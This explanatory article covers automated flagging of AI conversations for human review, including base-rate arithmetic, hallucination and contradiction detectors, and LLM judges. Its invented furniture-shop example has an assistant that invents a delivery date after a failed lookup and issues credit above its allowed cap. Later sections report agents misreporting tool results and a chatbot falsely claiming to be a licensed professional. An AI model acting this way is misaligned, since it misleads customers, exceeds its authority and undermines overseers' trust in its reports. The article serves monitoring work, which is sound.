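# Automated flagging of problematic AI conversations for human review

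## What does it mean to flag a conversation for human review?

Automated flagging uses software to search a large set of conversations between people and a language model and pick out the ones a human should read. A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies now connect these models to customer records, booking systems and payment tools. The software flags conversations with features that tend to accompany problems, such as a failed database lookup or a customer asking the same thing twice. A human reviewer then works out what, if anything, went wrong.

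Flagging is needed because human reviewers can read only a small share of conversations. Suppose a support service handles 100,000 conversations a day. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each can read about a hundred in a working day, so a team of five reads half of one percent. Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) write in *Signals*, a study from the cloud company DigitalOcean, that "manual review does not scale" and that running a second language model over every conversation costs too much at that volume. Prices may change, but even then somebody has to choose which conversations the five reviewers read.

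### One conversation with five problems

In an invented example, a customer of an online furniture shop asks when a desk will arrive. The shop's assistant is a language model that can look up orders and issue store credit. It sends the order number to the database and gets a timeout error, but still replies that the desk has left the warehouse and will arrive on Thursday. The customer asks what it would cost to cancel, and the assistant says cancelling is free at any time before delivery. Later, in an answer about colours, it mentions a 15 percent fee for cancelling an order that has left the warehouse. The customer repeats the question about the cost of cancelling in slightly different words. The assistant apologises and issues a 60 dollar credit. The shop's written rules cap such credits at 25 dollars without staff approval.

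| Problem | Where it appears | A check that software could run |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | The order lookup times out | Search the tool results for error codes |
| Unsupported claim | Delivery on Thursday, with no lookup result behind it | Compare the claim with the results in the record |
| Contradiction | Free cancellation, then a 15 percent fee | Compare the assistant's statements in pairs |
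| Repeated question | The cost of cancelling, twice | Measure how similar the customer's messages are |
| Policy breach | A credit of 60 dollars against a cap of 25 | Compare the amount with the cap |

The *trace* of such a conversation is its full record, including what the assistant exchanged with outside software. A *tool call* is a request the model makes to that software. The lookup and the credit are both tool calls.

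Several of these labels are narrower than they sound. An *unsupported claim* is a statement that the available evidence does not support. It may still be true, and the desk may well arrive on Thursday. A *contradiction* requires two statements by the same model that cannot both be true, with no legitimate change in between. If the assistant had said the desk was in the warehouse at noon and on a lorry at three, there would be nothing to flag, because the desk could have moved. The failed lookup is easy to find only because it left an error message. If the database had returned another customer's order with no error message, that would have been a *silent tool error*, and a search for error codes would have missed it. The repeated question comes from the customer, so it is only a sign of a possible problem with the assistant's earlier answers.

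A person reading this trace would probably also see that the timeout led to the invented delivery date, a connection the five checks would miss because they run separately.

### Signals, flags and the programs behind them

A *signal* is a feature of a conversation that software can compute and that suggests a problem is more likely. A *flag* is a mark placed on a conversation when one or more signals pass a threshold. Somebody chooses that threshold, and a lower one flags more bad conversations but also more sound ones.

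Many signals need only simple rules. Chen and colleagues compute all of theirs without calling a model. They match phrases such as a request to talk to a human, compare nearby messages for rewording, and look for a tool call that the assistant repeats with identical inputs. They call signals "descriptive markers" and "not quality scores", partly because quality depends on who is asking, since a terse answer may suit an expert but frustrate a beginner. In their test on simulated airline and shop conversations, the conversations selected using signals were more useful to annotators than those selected at random. They acknowledge that their rules will miss a conversation that runs smoothly but is factually wrong.

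Other signals come from models. An *entailment model* classifies whether one text follows from another, conflicts with it, or does neither. Given the assistant's two statements about cancelling, it should output a conflict. An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) prompted to assess another model's output. The shop could give one the trace and the rule book and ask whether the assistant broke a rule. The reply will look like a verdict, often with reasons, but it can be wrong too, so it is one more signal for choosing what to read.

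*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools over long tasks, has a written list of conditions that send a trace to a person:

- several LLM judges reach materially different outcomes;
- a judge's confidence falls below a set threshold;
- fixed checks establish what happened in the environment but leave open whether the agent was right to refuse or to go ahead;
- something irregular happened during the run and its bearing on safety is unclear;
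- the evidence supports more than one reading of the agent's behaviour.

The reviewer receives a packet with the user's aim, the relevant rule, the disputed part of the trace, the tool calls and their results, the state of the environment before and after, and each judge's label and confidence. Every condition on the list describes a doubt rather than a finding that the agent misbehaved.

### Ranking, deciding and measuring

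People use the word "detection" for three jobs that need different things from the software.

*Ranking*, or *triage*, determines which conversations people read first. It works as long as bad conversations are more common near the top of the list than in the list as a whole. *Deciding* means judging whether a particular conversation went wrong, and how. Each mistake affects someone, such as a developer who spends a week repairing the wrong component. *Measuring* means estimating what share of all conversations go wrong, for instance to learn whether last week's update helped. Individual mistakes matter less here if the analyst knows how often the software makes them.

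Medicine has long separated ranking people by risk from deciding who has a disease. AFMC's *Chapter 9 Screening*, part of a Canadian public-health textbook, describes screening as a way to find people at higher risk, who then go on to further investigation. Only that investigation identifies who has the disease. The chapter also calls the difference between a screening test and a diagnostic test subtle, since it can depend on how much risk the person already carried before the test. Similarly, software that is somewhat reliable on conversations that already look suspicious can be unreliable on ordinary ones.

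*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tested how well language models sort patients' messages. Even the strongest set-ups misclassified a substantial fraction, and the category for urgent review by a clinician remained unreliable. The researchers advised against letting any of the models work alone, but thought they could be useful for prioritizing messages for people and passing on uncertain cases. Their estimate of how well this could work assumed that people would correctly label every case passed to them. The researchers treat that estimate as an upper bound because those cases are ambiguous and real clinicians may label them inconsistently.

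### A worked example

Return to the service with 100,000 conversations, and suppose that 2 percent of them are bad in some agreed sense. That share is the *base rate*. A detector flags 80 percent of the bad conversations, which is its *recall* (also called sensitivity). It also flags 10 percent of the sound ones, which is its *false-positive rate*. The counts follow:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
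|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Sound | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,400 | 88,600 | 100,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are bad: 1,600 out of 11,400, or 14 percent.

This detector is good for ranking. If the five reviewers read 500 conversations picked at random from the 11,400 flagged ones, they find about 70 bad ones. If they picked 500 at random from the whole log, they would find about 10, and they would have to read 3,500 to find 70. A detector that also scores how suspicious each flagged conversation is could do better.

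The same detector is terrible at deciding which conversations are bad, because 86 percent of its flags are wrong. Anyone who treated its flags as findings would wrongly fault 9,800 sound conversations and miss 400 bad ones.

The flagger's raw output also doesn't measure how common problems are. It flags 11.4 percent of conversations when 2 percent are bad, so the flag rate needs a correction before it can be used to estimate the problem rate. The random sample of 500 was a poor way to find problems, but it gives an unbiased estimate of their rate. Ten of the 500 were bad, which is 2 percent, with a margin of error from about 1 to about 3.6 percent.

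This gets worse when the problem is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) warns that conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so uncommon that small differences in how the company measures them can significantly change the reported numbers. In the table's example, raising the false-positive rate from 10 to 11 percent would add 980 flags, almost half the number of bad conversations in the log, even though the assistant's behavior hasn't changed.

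Precision, then, is not a fixed property of a detector. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate, and

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

With the same *r* and *f* as above, precision is about 80 percent at a base rate of 33 percent, but less than 1 percent at a base rate of 0.1 percent.

*Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2011) used 4,692 calls from trials, held around 2000, of How May I Help You, an AT&T customer-care line that took spoken requests. A call counted as problematic if the caller hung up, a human agent listening in took over, or the system carried out the wrong task. About 33 percent of calls met that description. After two exchanges, the predictor had caught 49.5 percent of the problematic calls, and 79.7 percent of its warnings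 were right. It wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the successful calls. If only 2 percent of calls were problematic, the same detection and false-alarm rates would lower precision from roughly 80 percent to roughly 15. Precision measured on a test set with many failures is therefore a poor guide to precision in a service with few.

The AT&T calls also show which failures a detector tends to miss. The predictor flagged 64 percent of the hang-ups and 59 percent of the takeovers, but only 31.5 percent of the calls in which the system completed the wrong task. In one of those, a caller wanted to know the size of a bill, but the system mistook this for a request to charge a call to another number, collected the digits and thanked the caller. A call like that gives a detector few signs of trouble. The labels were also unreliable, as Walker and colleagues acknowledged, because a caller may hang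 up out of frustration or because a child has started crying.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, from May 2026, signs that a user may harm themselves or others can be subtle, spread over several messages, or hidden in otherwise ordinary conversation.

A review queue can be useful even when most of the items in it are fine. In *EviSearch* (2026), AI agents extract data from clinical-trial reports into a table, and a person checks the cells on which the agents disagree. This queue held 15.6 percent of the cells and 40 percent of the errors. Only 27 percent of the flagged cells were wrong, but reviewing them raised the table's accuracy from 91.70 to 95.22 percent, while reviewing the same number of cells at random raised it only to 93.00 percent. The other 60 percent of the errors were outside the queue. When reviewers also checked the cells that both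 extraction agents had left empty, accuracy reached 98.04 percent, but this meant reviewing 63.4 percent of the table in total.

### Where the idea came from

Search researchers faced this problem first. Few users rate their results, so researchers in the 2000s looked for signs of satisfaction in logs of user behaviour. *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005) found that clicks, time spent on a page and the way a session ended, taken together, predicted users' reported satisfaction well. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) treated a run of reworded queries as evidence that the earlier results had fallen short. Radlinski and Joachims inferred that if a searcher clicks nothing, rewords the query and then clicks a result, that result is probably more relevant than the top two from the first query. Human judges agreed with this inference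 84.5 percent of the time, and with one another 86.4 percent of the time. The inference only compares results, and Radlinski and Joachims doubted that clicks could support absolute grades. The comparison can also be wrong, because rewording sometimes makes the top result worse. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback*, judges who saw a difference between the top results of two queries in a chain preferred the later one 70 percent of the time and the earlier one 30 percent. At Microsoft, Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond Clicks*, reduced the idea to a rule that a similar query within about five minutes implies dissatisfaction. They noted that the rule fails when someone looks up the heights of several celebrities, typing "how tall is" many times in quick succession and getting the right answer each time. The rule also misses dissatisfied users who give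 up.

In October 2015, chatbot researchers held a shared contest on a similar task, which Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues described the following year in *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge*. Six teams built detectors that read a Japanese chat up to a given system utterance and labelled that utterance as no breakdown, a possible breakdown (hard to continue smoothly) or a breakdown (hard to continue). In one of the organisers' examples, the system contradicts itself by remarking that it is nice to go shopping alone and, two turns later, that it is fun to go with somebody. Thirty people labelled each test utterance, and their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). With the two breakdown labels merged, the best detector reached an F-measure (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.798; on clear breakdowns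 alone the best score was 0.468. The higher score is only slightly better than a program could get by flagging every utterance. Annotators chose one of the two breakdown labels about 63 percent of the time, and if the majority labels fell in similar proportions, such a program would have scored about 0.77. Because the annotators disagreed so much, the organisers also scored detectors on how closely they predicted the spread of the thirty opinions. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) and *ChatChecker* (2025) both test detectors built on large language models on data from the contest's fifth edition. *ChatChecker* leaves out the scores based on the spread of opinion because its detector does not model that spread, so an utterance that divided the annotators counts the same as one on which they all agreed.

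## Can software tell when a claim lacks support?

A program could flag the furniture shop's promise of Thursday delivery as unsupported by comparing it with the trace, without any information about desks. But this wouldn't show whether the date is right, which is what the customer mostly wants to know. Researchers use *hallucination* for both unsupported claims and false ones, which causes much of the confusion about how well detectors work.

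### Four things a detector may look for

Suppose the assistant also writes, "The top is solid oak, a lovely wood for a study." Software could check whether the shop's product page backs the claim about oak, whether the page refutes it, or whether the claim is false regardless of the page. It also needs a rule for "a lovely wood for a study", which is an opinion and needs no support. The labels for the oak claim depend on the page and on the desk:

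| Product page | Actual top | Not backed by the page | Refuted by the page | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wooden top" | Oak | Yes | No | No |
| "Wooden top" | Pine | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Pine top" (out of date) | Oak | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Oak top" (a typing error) | Pine | No | No | Yes |

A check that flags everything missing from the page would also flag the opinion in all four rows. In the last row, comparison with the page cannot reveal the error, because the page contains it.

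Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two main criteria into symbols. Write *R* for the reference text and *c* for a claim in the answer. *R* ⊨ *c* means that *R* gives enough evidence for *c*, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that *R* contradicts it. An answer fails on *faithfulness* if it contains any claim for which

$$R \not\models c$$

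and it fails on *factual correctness* if it contains any claim for which

$$R \models \neg c \quad \text{or} \quad \big(\text{verifiable}(c) \wedge \neg\,\text{true}(c)\big)$$

A verifiable claim contains a specific detail, such as a name, a date or a number. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference, as in the first row, fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness.

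For a shop checking its own assistant, faithfulness is usually the right test. The assistant can get a parcel's delivery date only from a lookup, so giving a date without a lookup result is a fault even if the date turns out to be correct. Someone who asks a general chatbot about the Thirty Years' War supplies no source, so the only possible test is factual correctness.

### Splitting an answer into claims

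A source may support only part of a sentence. "The desk ships free, arrives flat-packed and has a ten-year guarantee" makes three claims, and the product page might back two of them. FActScore, a method from 2023, therefore splits text into short "atomic" facts. *Wyvern* (2026) explains that a single yes-or-no label does not fit a sentence that contains several pieces of information. A typical program, often itself a language model, lists the claims, replaces pronouns so that each claim makes sense alone, and drops any that can't be checked. It then finds a relevant passage for each remaining claim and tests whether the passage backs it.

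*TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chat agents that give emotional support, adapts this procedure to conversation. Its checker first determines whether the latest reply contains facts or advice that depend on the user's situation. If so, it breaks the reply into minimal facts and looks for each one in the user's earlier messages and in the tool results. It allows reasonable generalisations and skips comforting remarks and generic coping tips. A shop could use similar rules to stop remarks like "a lovely wood for a study" from filling the review queue.

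How software splits an answer into claims can change the result. *Mycelium*, a meta-study of hallucination detection (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), treats splitting as part of the detector because it determines which units the software checks and how many there are. If a program splits an answer into five claims and one is unsupported, 80 percent of the claims have support. If it combines the four supported claims into two, the figure for the same answer drops to 67 percent. The number of claims matters less when any unsupported claim triggers a flag, but the software will still miss an unsupported claim if the splitter discards it as uncheckable.

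The flag is especially useful to a reviewer because it points to a particular claim. *GANDR* (2026), a system that checks each claim as it writes a legal answer, attaches a record of those checks to every answer. The record reached an F1 score (F-measure) of 0.84 in validation, on questions that came with the relevant legal texts.

Software may be able to check prices, dates and order numbers without a language model. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a product from their company, FlowX.AI, that searches the source document for each extracted value. It tries an exact match, then an approximate one, then a search near an expected label such as "Total:". It also checks that the lines of an invoice add up. Such checks take almost no computing power and can catch plausible invented values that a language model would miss. They can also reject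 values because of how numbers are formatted. *VERITYGATE* (2026), which checks model-written summaries of structured data, included a small study in which three people accepted the values in four items that the software had rejected. The software had rejected them mainly because it could not match 2400.0 with 2400.00.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes the source as its premise and the claim as its hypothesis, and returns the probability that the claim follows from the source. It needs a source but no access to the model that wrote the answer, and it can be far smaller than a chatbot. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, calls it the standard baseline for services that run on another company's model and are limited to one pass over each answer. Marín objects that when it fails, it returns a number but no diagnosis.

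A model can perform badly if it checks whether a source supports an answer when the task is to check whether the answer is factually correct. Valjakka and colleagues gave an entailment model 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, together with the short reference answers from the question sets. Human annotators had judged the answers for factual correctness. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model missed only 6 of the 401 bad answers, but it also flagged 468 of the 499 sound ones, or 94 percent. Most full sentences contain something that a two-word reference answer lacks, so the model correctly flagged many true answers as unsupported by the reference. With a threshold of 0.01, which the researchers chose using the human labels, it still flagged 187 sound answers and missed 120 bad ones.

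A program could use less computation by skipping entailment and measuring how similar the answer is to the question, or to known good answers, using numerical representations of the text called embeddings. Marín argues that this cannot work for a class of errors. A model asked for the capital of Australia may answer "Sydney" or "Canberra". Both words fit the question equally well, so similarity doesn't show which is true.

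### Asking the model again

Resampling tests a claim without consulting a source. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, runs the same question through the model several times and checks whether the new answers agree with the original. The idea is that facts the model learned in training will recur across answers, while invented details will vary.

Semantic entropy, from the same period, measures the disagreement. The software groups the sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other. If a share *p*<sub>k</sub> of the samples falls into group *k*, a simple version of the score is

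$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose the shop reruns its delivery question ten times after the failed lookup and gets Thursday five times, Friday three times and Monday twice. Then *H* is about 1.03, and the spread suggests that the date has no basis. If all ten answers are Thursday, *H* is zero.

Checking each query takes 5 to 20 generations, according to Marín, which is hard to justify for every conversation in a large log. The reported scores were good for their time, with semantic entropy reaching an AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

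The bigger problem is errors that the model repeats every time. Their entropy is zero, the same as for a firmly known fact, so no threshold can separate the two. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers per question and called an error self-consistent if all of them meant the same as the original. They tested semantic entropy with four open models on two question sets. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about chance level or worse.

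Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, while the number of self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, stayed about level or rose slightly. If that pattern has continued, resampling catches a smaller share of errors as models improve. A shop's AI assistant may well make self-consistent errors. If its instructions contain last year's cancellation fee, all ten samples will quote it.

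Later work uses a second model, since different models tend to repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore fed the answers to another model and trained a small classifier, or probe, on that model's internal activations. Combining this probe with one on the original model raised AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.73 to 0.83, with the probes trained on a different question set. The method requires access to the internals of both models. A company that rents its chatbot through an API usually can't access the chatbot's internals, though it could run the second model itself.

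### A judge with the source in view

An LLM judge reads the answer next to the source and reports whether the source backs it. It copes with paraphrase better than string matching does and can give a reason. It needs the source, a prompt that spells out the criterion, and at least one extra model call per conversation, or one per claim if the software splits the answer first. Without the source it falls back on what it learned in training. (Judges also have general weaknesses that matter more once somebody treats their output as a verdict.)

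A company can limit the cost by running the expensive judge only on answers that a cheaper detector has flagged. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, first ran all 2,989 test answers through Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations. Only 36 to 57 percent of its flags were right, depending on the set-up, because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then reread each flagged answer and sorted it into contradiction, unsupported addition, omission, refusal or unclear, and the paper counted only the first two. This second check removes false alarms, but it can't catch errors that Lynx missed.

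### Results on real conversations

Many detector tests use errors that researchers planted or provoked. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) instead built a benchmark, AuthenHallu, from people's chats with 25 language models between April and August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers, left out topics dominated by stories and code, where correctness is hard to judge, and sampled 400 across the remaining topics. Three people labelled the first 200 with moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.591), and one of them labelled the rest.

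They found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4 percent. For mathematics and number problems the share was 60 percent. These are 2023 models and a selected set of chats, so the rate is no guide to a service running today. The detection results have aged less, since some of the checkers came out in 2025. Each of six open models read one question and its answer, with no source and no search, and decided whether the answer contained a hallucination:

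| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.9 | 72.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.9 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9 | 45.8 |

Qwen-3-32B would be reasonably useful for deciding which answers to read first. Reviewers who read only the answers it flagged would find bad ones twice as often as reviewers who picked at random. But judging by its scores, it also flagged about 17 percent of the sound answers. With the same error rates in a service where 2 percent of answers are bad, only about 7 percent of the answers it flagged would be bad.

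Majority votes among three or five models did not beat the best single model, and Ren and colleagues suspect that the models make the same mistakes. Showing Qwen-3-32B the first exchange when it judged the second raised its precision to 68.5 percent but cut its recall to 60.6 percent. This added context made most other models slightly worse overall.

Some of the missed cases have little to do with whether a claim is supported. Of the 251 hallucinations, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with what the user had asked for, and 9 with the conversation or the answer itself. In one of the 85, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead. A program that looks for unsupported claims would correctly not flag that answer.

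Legal conversations give a better picture of source checking. Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, tested a detector on 115 chats between legal experts and a chatbot for Indian consumer law. The experts were probing the bot, so these are not ordinary customers, but the chats run to about seven turns and the bot answers from a collection of legal documents. The detector works in stages:

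1. It retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot used and summarises the earlier conversation.
2. A language model lists every suspicious sentence, with a reason.
3. A second prompt scores each suspicion from 1 to 5 for severity and drops anything below 4.
4. The software compiles the remaining suspicions for the whole chat.

When the bot answered a question about consumer courts in Tripura, the detector first listed the name of a state commission, two phone numbers and the closing offer to help, none of which appeared in the retrieved documents. It then scored the items for severity and dropped only the offer. Using GPT-4o mini, the detector reached 54 percent precision and 94 percent recall. Two detectors built for single answers had recall above 96 percent, but their precision was around 30 percent because they flagged suggestions, clarifying questions and common-sense remarks.

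Missing context explains one of the remaining false alarms. The bot drafted a legal notice that included an email address the user had typed earlier in the chat, and the detector flagged the address because it was not in the legal documents. The detector also failed to flag a fluent but wrong street address for an Air India office in Bangalore, although the documents did not contain that address either.

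The recall figure may be too high, because annotators worked with the detector's output when they marked the chats, and people easily overlook what a tool has left unmarked. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a study of answers based on heart-disease guidelines, acknowledges a similar gap. Experts audited only questions on which the checker had flagged something, so the study's recall figure covers 59 confirmed hallucinations and excludes any in questions the checker never flagged. The researchers examined the claims the checker had accepted separately to estimate what it had missed.

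The legal detector also used about 69,000 tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) per chat, compared with 27,500 for the chatbot itself, or 2.52 times as many. Anaokar and colleagues consider this practical for auditing finished chats.

Detectors did much worse on mental-health advice. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, collected 4,418 chatbot responses, of which 87, or 1.97 percent, contained hallucinations according to clinicians, patients, carers and administrators. GPT-4o mini caught 9.3 percent of them, GPT-5 caught 15.4 percent, and SelfCheckGPT caught 17.2 percent. GPT-5's accuracy was 93.6 percent, lower than the 98 percent that a program that flagged nothing would score across the full dataset.

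Some of these errors are hard to recognize as unsupported claims. One chatbot introduced itself as a licensed mental health professional. The judge gave this response a 2 on a ten-point hallucination scale and assessed it as mostly accurate. Apart from the claim about being licensed, the response may have been mostly accurate.

Hussain and colleagues did better by having a language model score separate features, such as invented names and professional tone, and training a conventional classifier on the scores. It reached 76.7 percent precision and 67.3 percent recall. But those figures come from samples balanced between good and bad responses. At the real rate of bad responses, 1.97 percent, the same error rates would give a precision of about 6 percent. A classifier that used only simple text statistics, such as length, punctuation and hedging words, came fairly close, with 69.1 percent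 precision and 64.4 percent recall, so it is unclear how much of the signal has to do with truth.

### How the benchmark shapes the score

Belikova and Rykov argue that a detection score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. In one of their examples, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks hallucinations by character, word, entity or sentence.

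They also tested this on 154 texts in which several people had marked the hallucinated passages. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and scored them against everyone else's. The score for exactly matching passages was 0.288 when the reference consisted of the characters that most of the others had marked, but 0.071 when it consisted of everything that anyone else had marked. Their own measure, which gives credit for any mark that lies inside a reference passage, rose from 0.410 to 0.750 under the same change. They point out that a detector can get a perfect score on this measure by marking only a single character in each passage.

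The source of a benchmark's errors also matters. Some benchmarks collect mistakes that models made on ordinary tasks, some provoke mistakes by withholding information, and some have a model write false answers on purpose. Marín warns that text written on instructions to be wrong carries traces of those instructions. A detector may learn to recognise the traces and then do badly on mistakes the model wasn't told to make.

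The labels themselves often come from software. Valjakka and colleagues list published tests that count an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeds a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the test. *CHORD* (2026), which proposes a detector that uses several models, avoids this method because a correct answer in different words scores low and a fluent wrong one can score high. It uses an LLM judge to label answers and separate refusals from hallucinations, and the researchers then group the refusals with correct answers.

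A judge brings the problem of the criterion back. Valjakka and colleagues ran seven judges over their 900 answers, first with a prompt in the style of faithfulness and then with one that asked for factual correctness and allowed true additions. The two strongest judges reacted very differently:

| Judge and prompt | Sound answers flagged (of 499) | Bad answers missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
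| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 54 | 58 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 would have been useless for picking out factual errors. It was following one reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction, so a stronger model would not necessarily have helped. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, the researchers varied the length and structure of the prompts but kept the criterion the same, and found no detectable difference. The rule that information missing from the reference is not automatically wrong did make a difference.

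The human labels are also judgements. Two annotators agreed well on a subset of 300 answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.808), but the main results use one person's labels. The comparison also takes factual correctness as the goal. Many of GPT-5.4's 381 "false alarms" would have been correct flags for a shop that wants to know when its assistant went beyond the order database.

### Newer models and harder material

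Current models check claims very well when they are given the right evidence. *SciTrue* (2026), an entry in a contest on checking scientific claims against evidence from papers, combined several models and reached a pair accuracy of 96.2 on the development set after adding GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It then came first or joint first in all four categories of the blind test. However, the system also made use of the contest's claims coming in pairs, which claims in conversation logs do not.

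Errors are harder to detect in an agent's trace than in a factual text. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu et al., November 2026) tested fourteen models on errors injected into encyclopedia-style texts, question-answering material and real agent traces. On the factual texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84 percent and most other models scored 50 to 70 percent. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point, so a program that always gave it would have scored 50 percent. On traces, the best result was 72.4 percent in English and 64.6 percent in Chinese. The injected errors included agents that acted on invented premises and agents that called the right tool and then misreported its result. To find these, a judge has to follow the trace and compare each statement with what the tool returned, because general knowledge is not enough. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1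 Pro, so later ones may do better.

On narrower tasks, judges tend to miss errors more often than they raise false alarms. *KG-Guard* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on answers drawn from a knowledge base, with the retrieved facts and reasoning provided, and found 85.3 percent precision but only 45.3 percent recall. The paper proposes a rival detector, which had 81.3 percent recall at similar precision. The gap was smaller in *Delulu* (2026), which tests whether judges notice invented functions and parameters in computer code. The six stronger judges had at least 93 percent precision, and recall across all judges ranged from about 72 to 94 percent.

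Software can mistake hedged answers for wrong ones. In a check reported in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3 percent of answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. It missed fewer than one in two hundred wrong answers, but it marked 8.5 percent of the correct ones as wrong, typically because they were cautious or incomplete.

Paying for the biggest model may not improve citation checking much. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared how well eight AI judges could tell whether a cited web page supports the claim attached to it. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, but the margins of error overlapped so much that the ranking means little. GPT-5 mini did best at the easier task of judging whether the page was relevant.

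When errors are rare, whether a detector is practical usually depends on its false-positive rate. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 20 hallucinations that experts had found in genuine scientific peer reviews. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of them and flagged 0.3 percent of the sound material. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, caught all 20 after special training but flagged 22.1 percent. At those rates, in the earlier example of 100,000 conversations with 2,000 bad ones, Claude Opus 4.7 would raise about 2,000 flags, 85 percent of them correct. Qwen3-32B would raise more than 23,000, with under 9 percent correct. Because the test had only 20 errors, Claude Opus 4.7's true recall could be anywhere from about 64 to 95 percent, and results on peer reviews may not carry over to customer chats. Still, a false-positive rate that low would let the five reviewers spend most of their day on conversations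 that are actually bad.

### What the reviewer should check

A useful flag shows the reviewer the claim, the evidence the software compared it with, and the criterion it applied. A flag that only labels a forty-message conversation "possible hallucination" is almost useless.

The reviewer first has to look for support in places the software did not check. The email address in the legal notice was in an earlier message from the user. In other cases the support may be in a tool result, in the assistant's standing instructions, or in a document that the search failed to retrieve. If the source contradicts the claim, the reviewer also needs to check whether the source is current, since an old product page can make a true statement look false. A flag from resampling shows only that the model gave different answers, so someone has to look the fact up.

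If the support really is missing, the reviewer can read backwards from the claim to find out why. In the desk's case, the reviewer would find the failed lookup and could then ask why the assistant gave a date instead of telling the customer about the failure.

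## Can software tell when a model contradicts itself?

A contradiction check compares the assistant's statements with one another, so it needs no product page or order database. In the desk conversation, software can find the contradiction between free cancellation and the 15 percent fee from the text alone. The check is difficult because a conversation contains many pairs of statements, and some look incompatible when they aren't.

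### Comparing statements in pairs

The usual method is to have an entailment model check whether one statement contradicts another. It comes from research on chatbots that gave inconsistent accounts of themselves, such as one that told its user it was a lawyer and then, when the user asked again in other words, said it was a doctor. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) applied entailment models to this problem, using about 310,000 training pairs built from chats in which people played invented characters. The paper's best model agreed with the labels on 92 percent of a human-checked test set. A model trained on image captions agreed on only 47 percent, so an off-the-shelf entailment model may do badly on conversation.

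To score a possible reply, Welleck and colleagues compared it with every sentence in the character's profile and kept the highest confidence among the pairs labelled as conflicts. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, applied the same idea to the conversation itself, in a task they named DECODE. Their software pairs a speaker's latest statement, *u*<sub>n</sub>, with each of that speaker's earlier statements, *u*<sub>i</sub>, and takes the maximum:

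$$\text{score}(u_n) = \max_{i<n} f(u_i, u_n)$$

Here *f* is the model's probability that the two statements conflict. The software flags the latest statement if the score passes a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. It can also show the earlier statement that produced the score, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it.

Nie and colleagues also tried giving the model all the earlier messages as one block of text. This did better than the pairwise model on contradictions that people had written deliberately (97 percent accuracy against 93) but worse on conversations with real chatbots (70 against 85). They then deleted the earlier statements that the last one contradicted. The block-of-text model correctly reported no contradiction in only 34 percent of these cases, compared with 78 percent for the pairwise model. It had apparently learned how contradicting sentences tend to sound, without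 checking them against the earlier messages.

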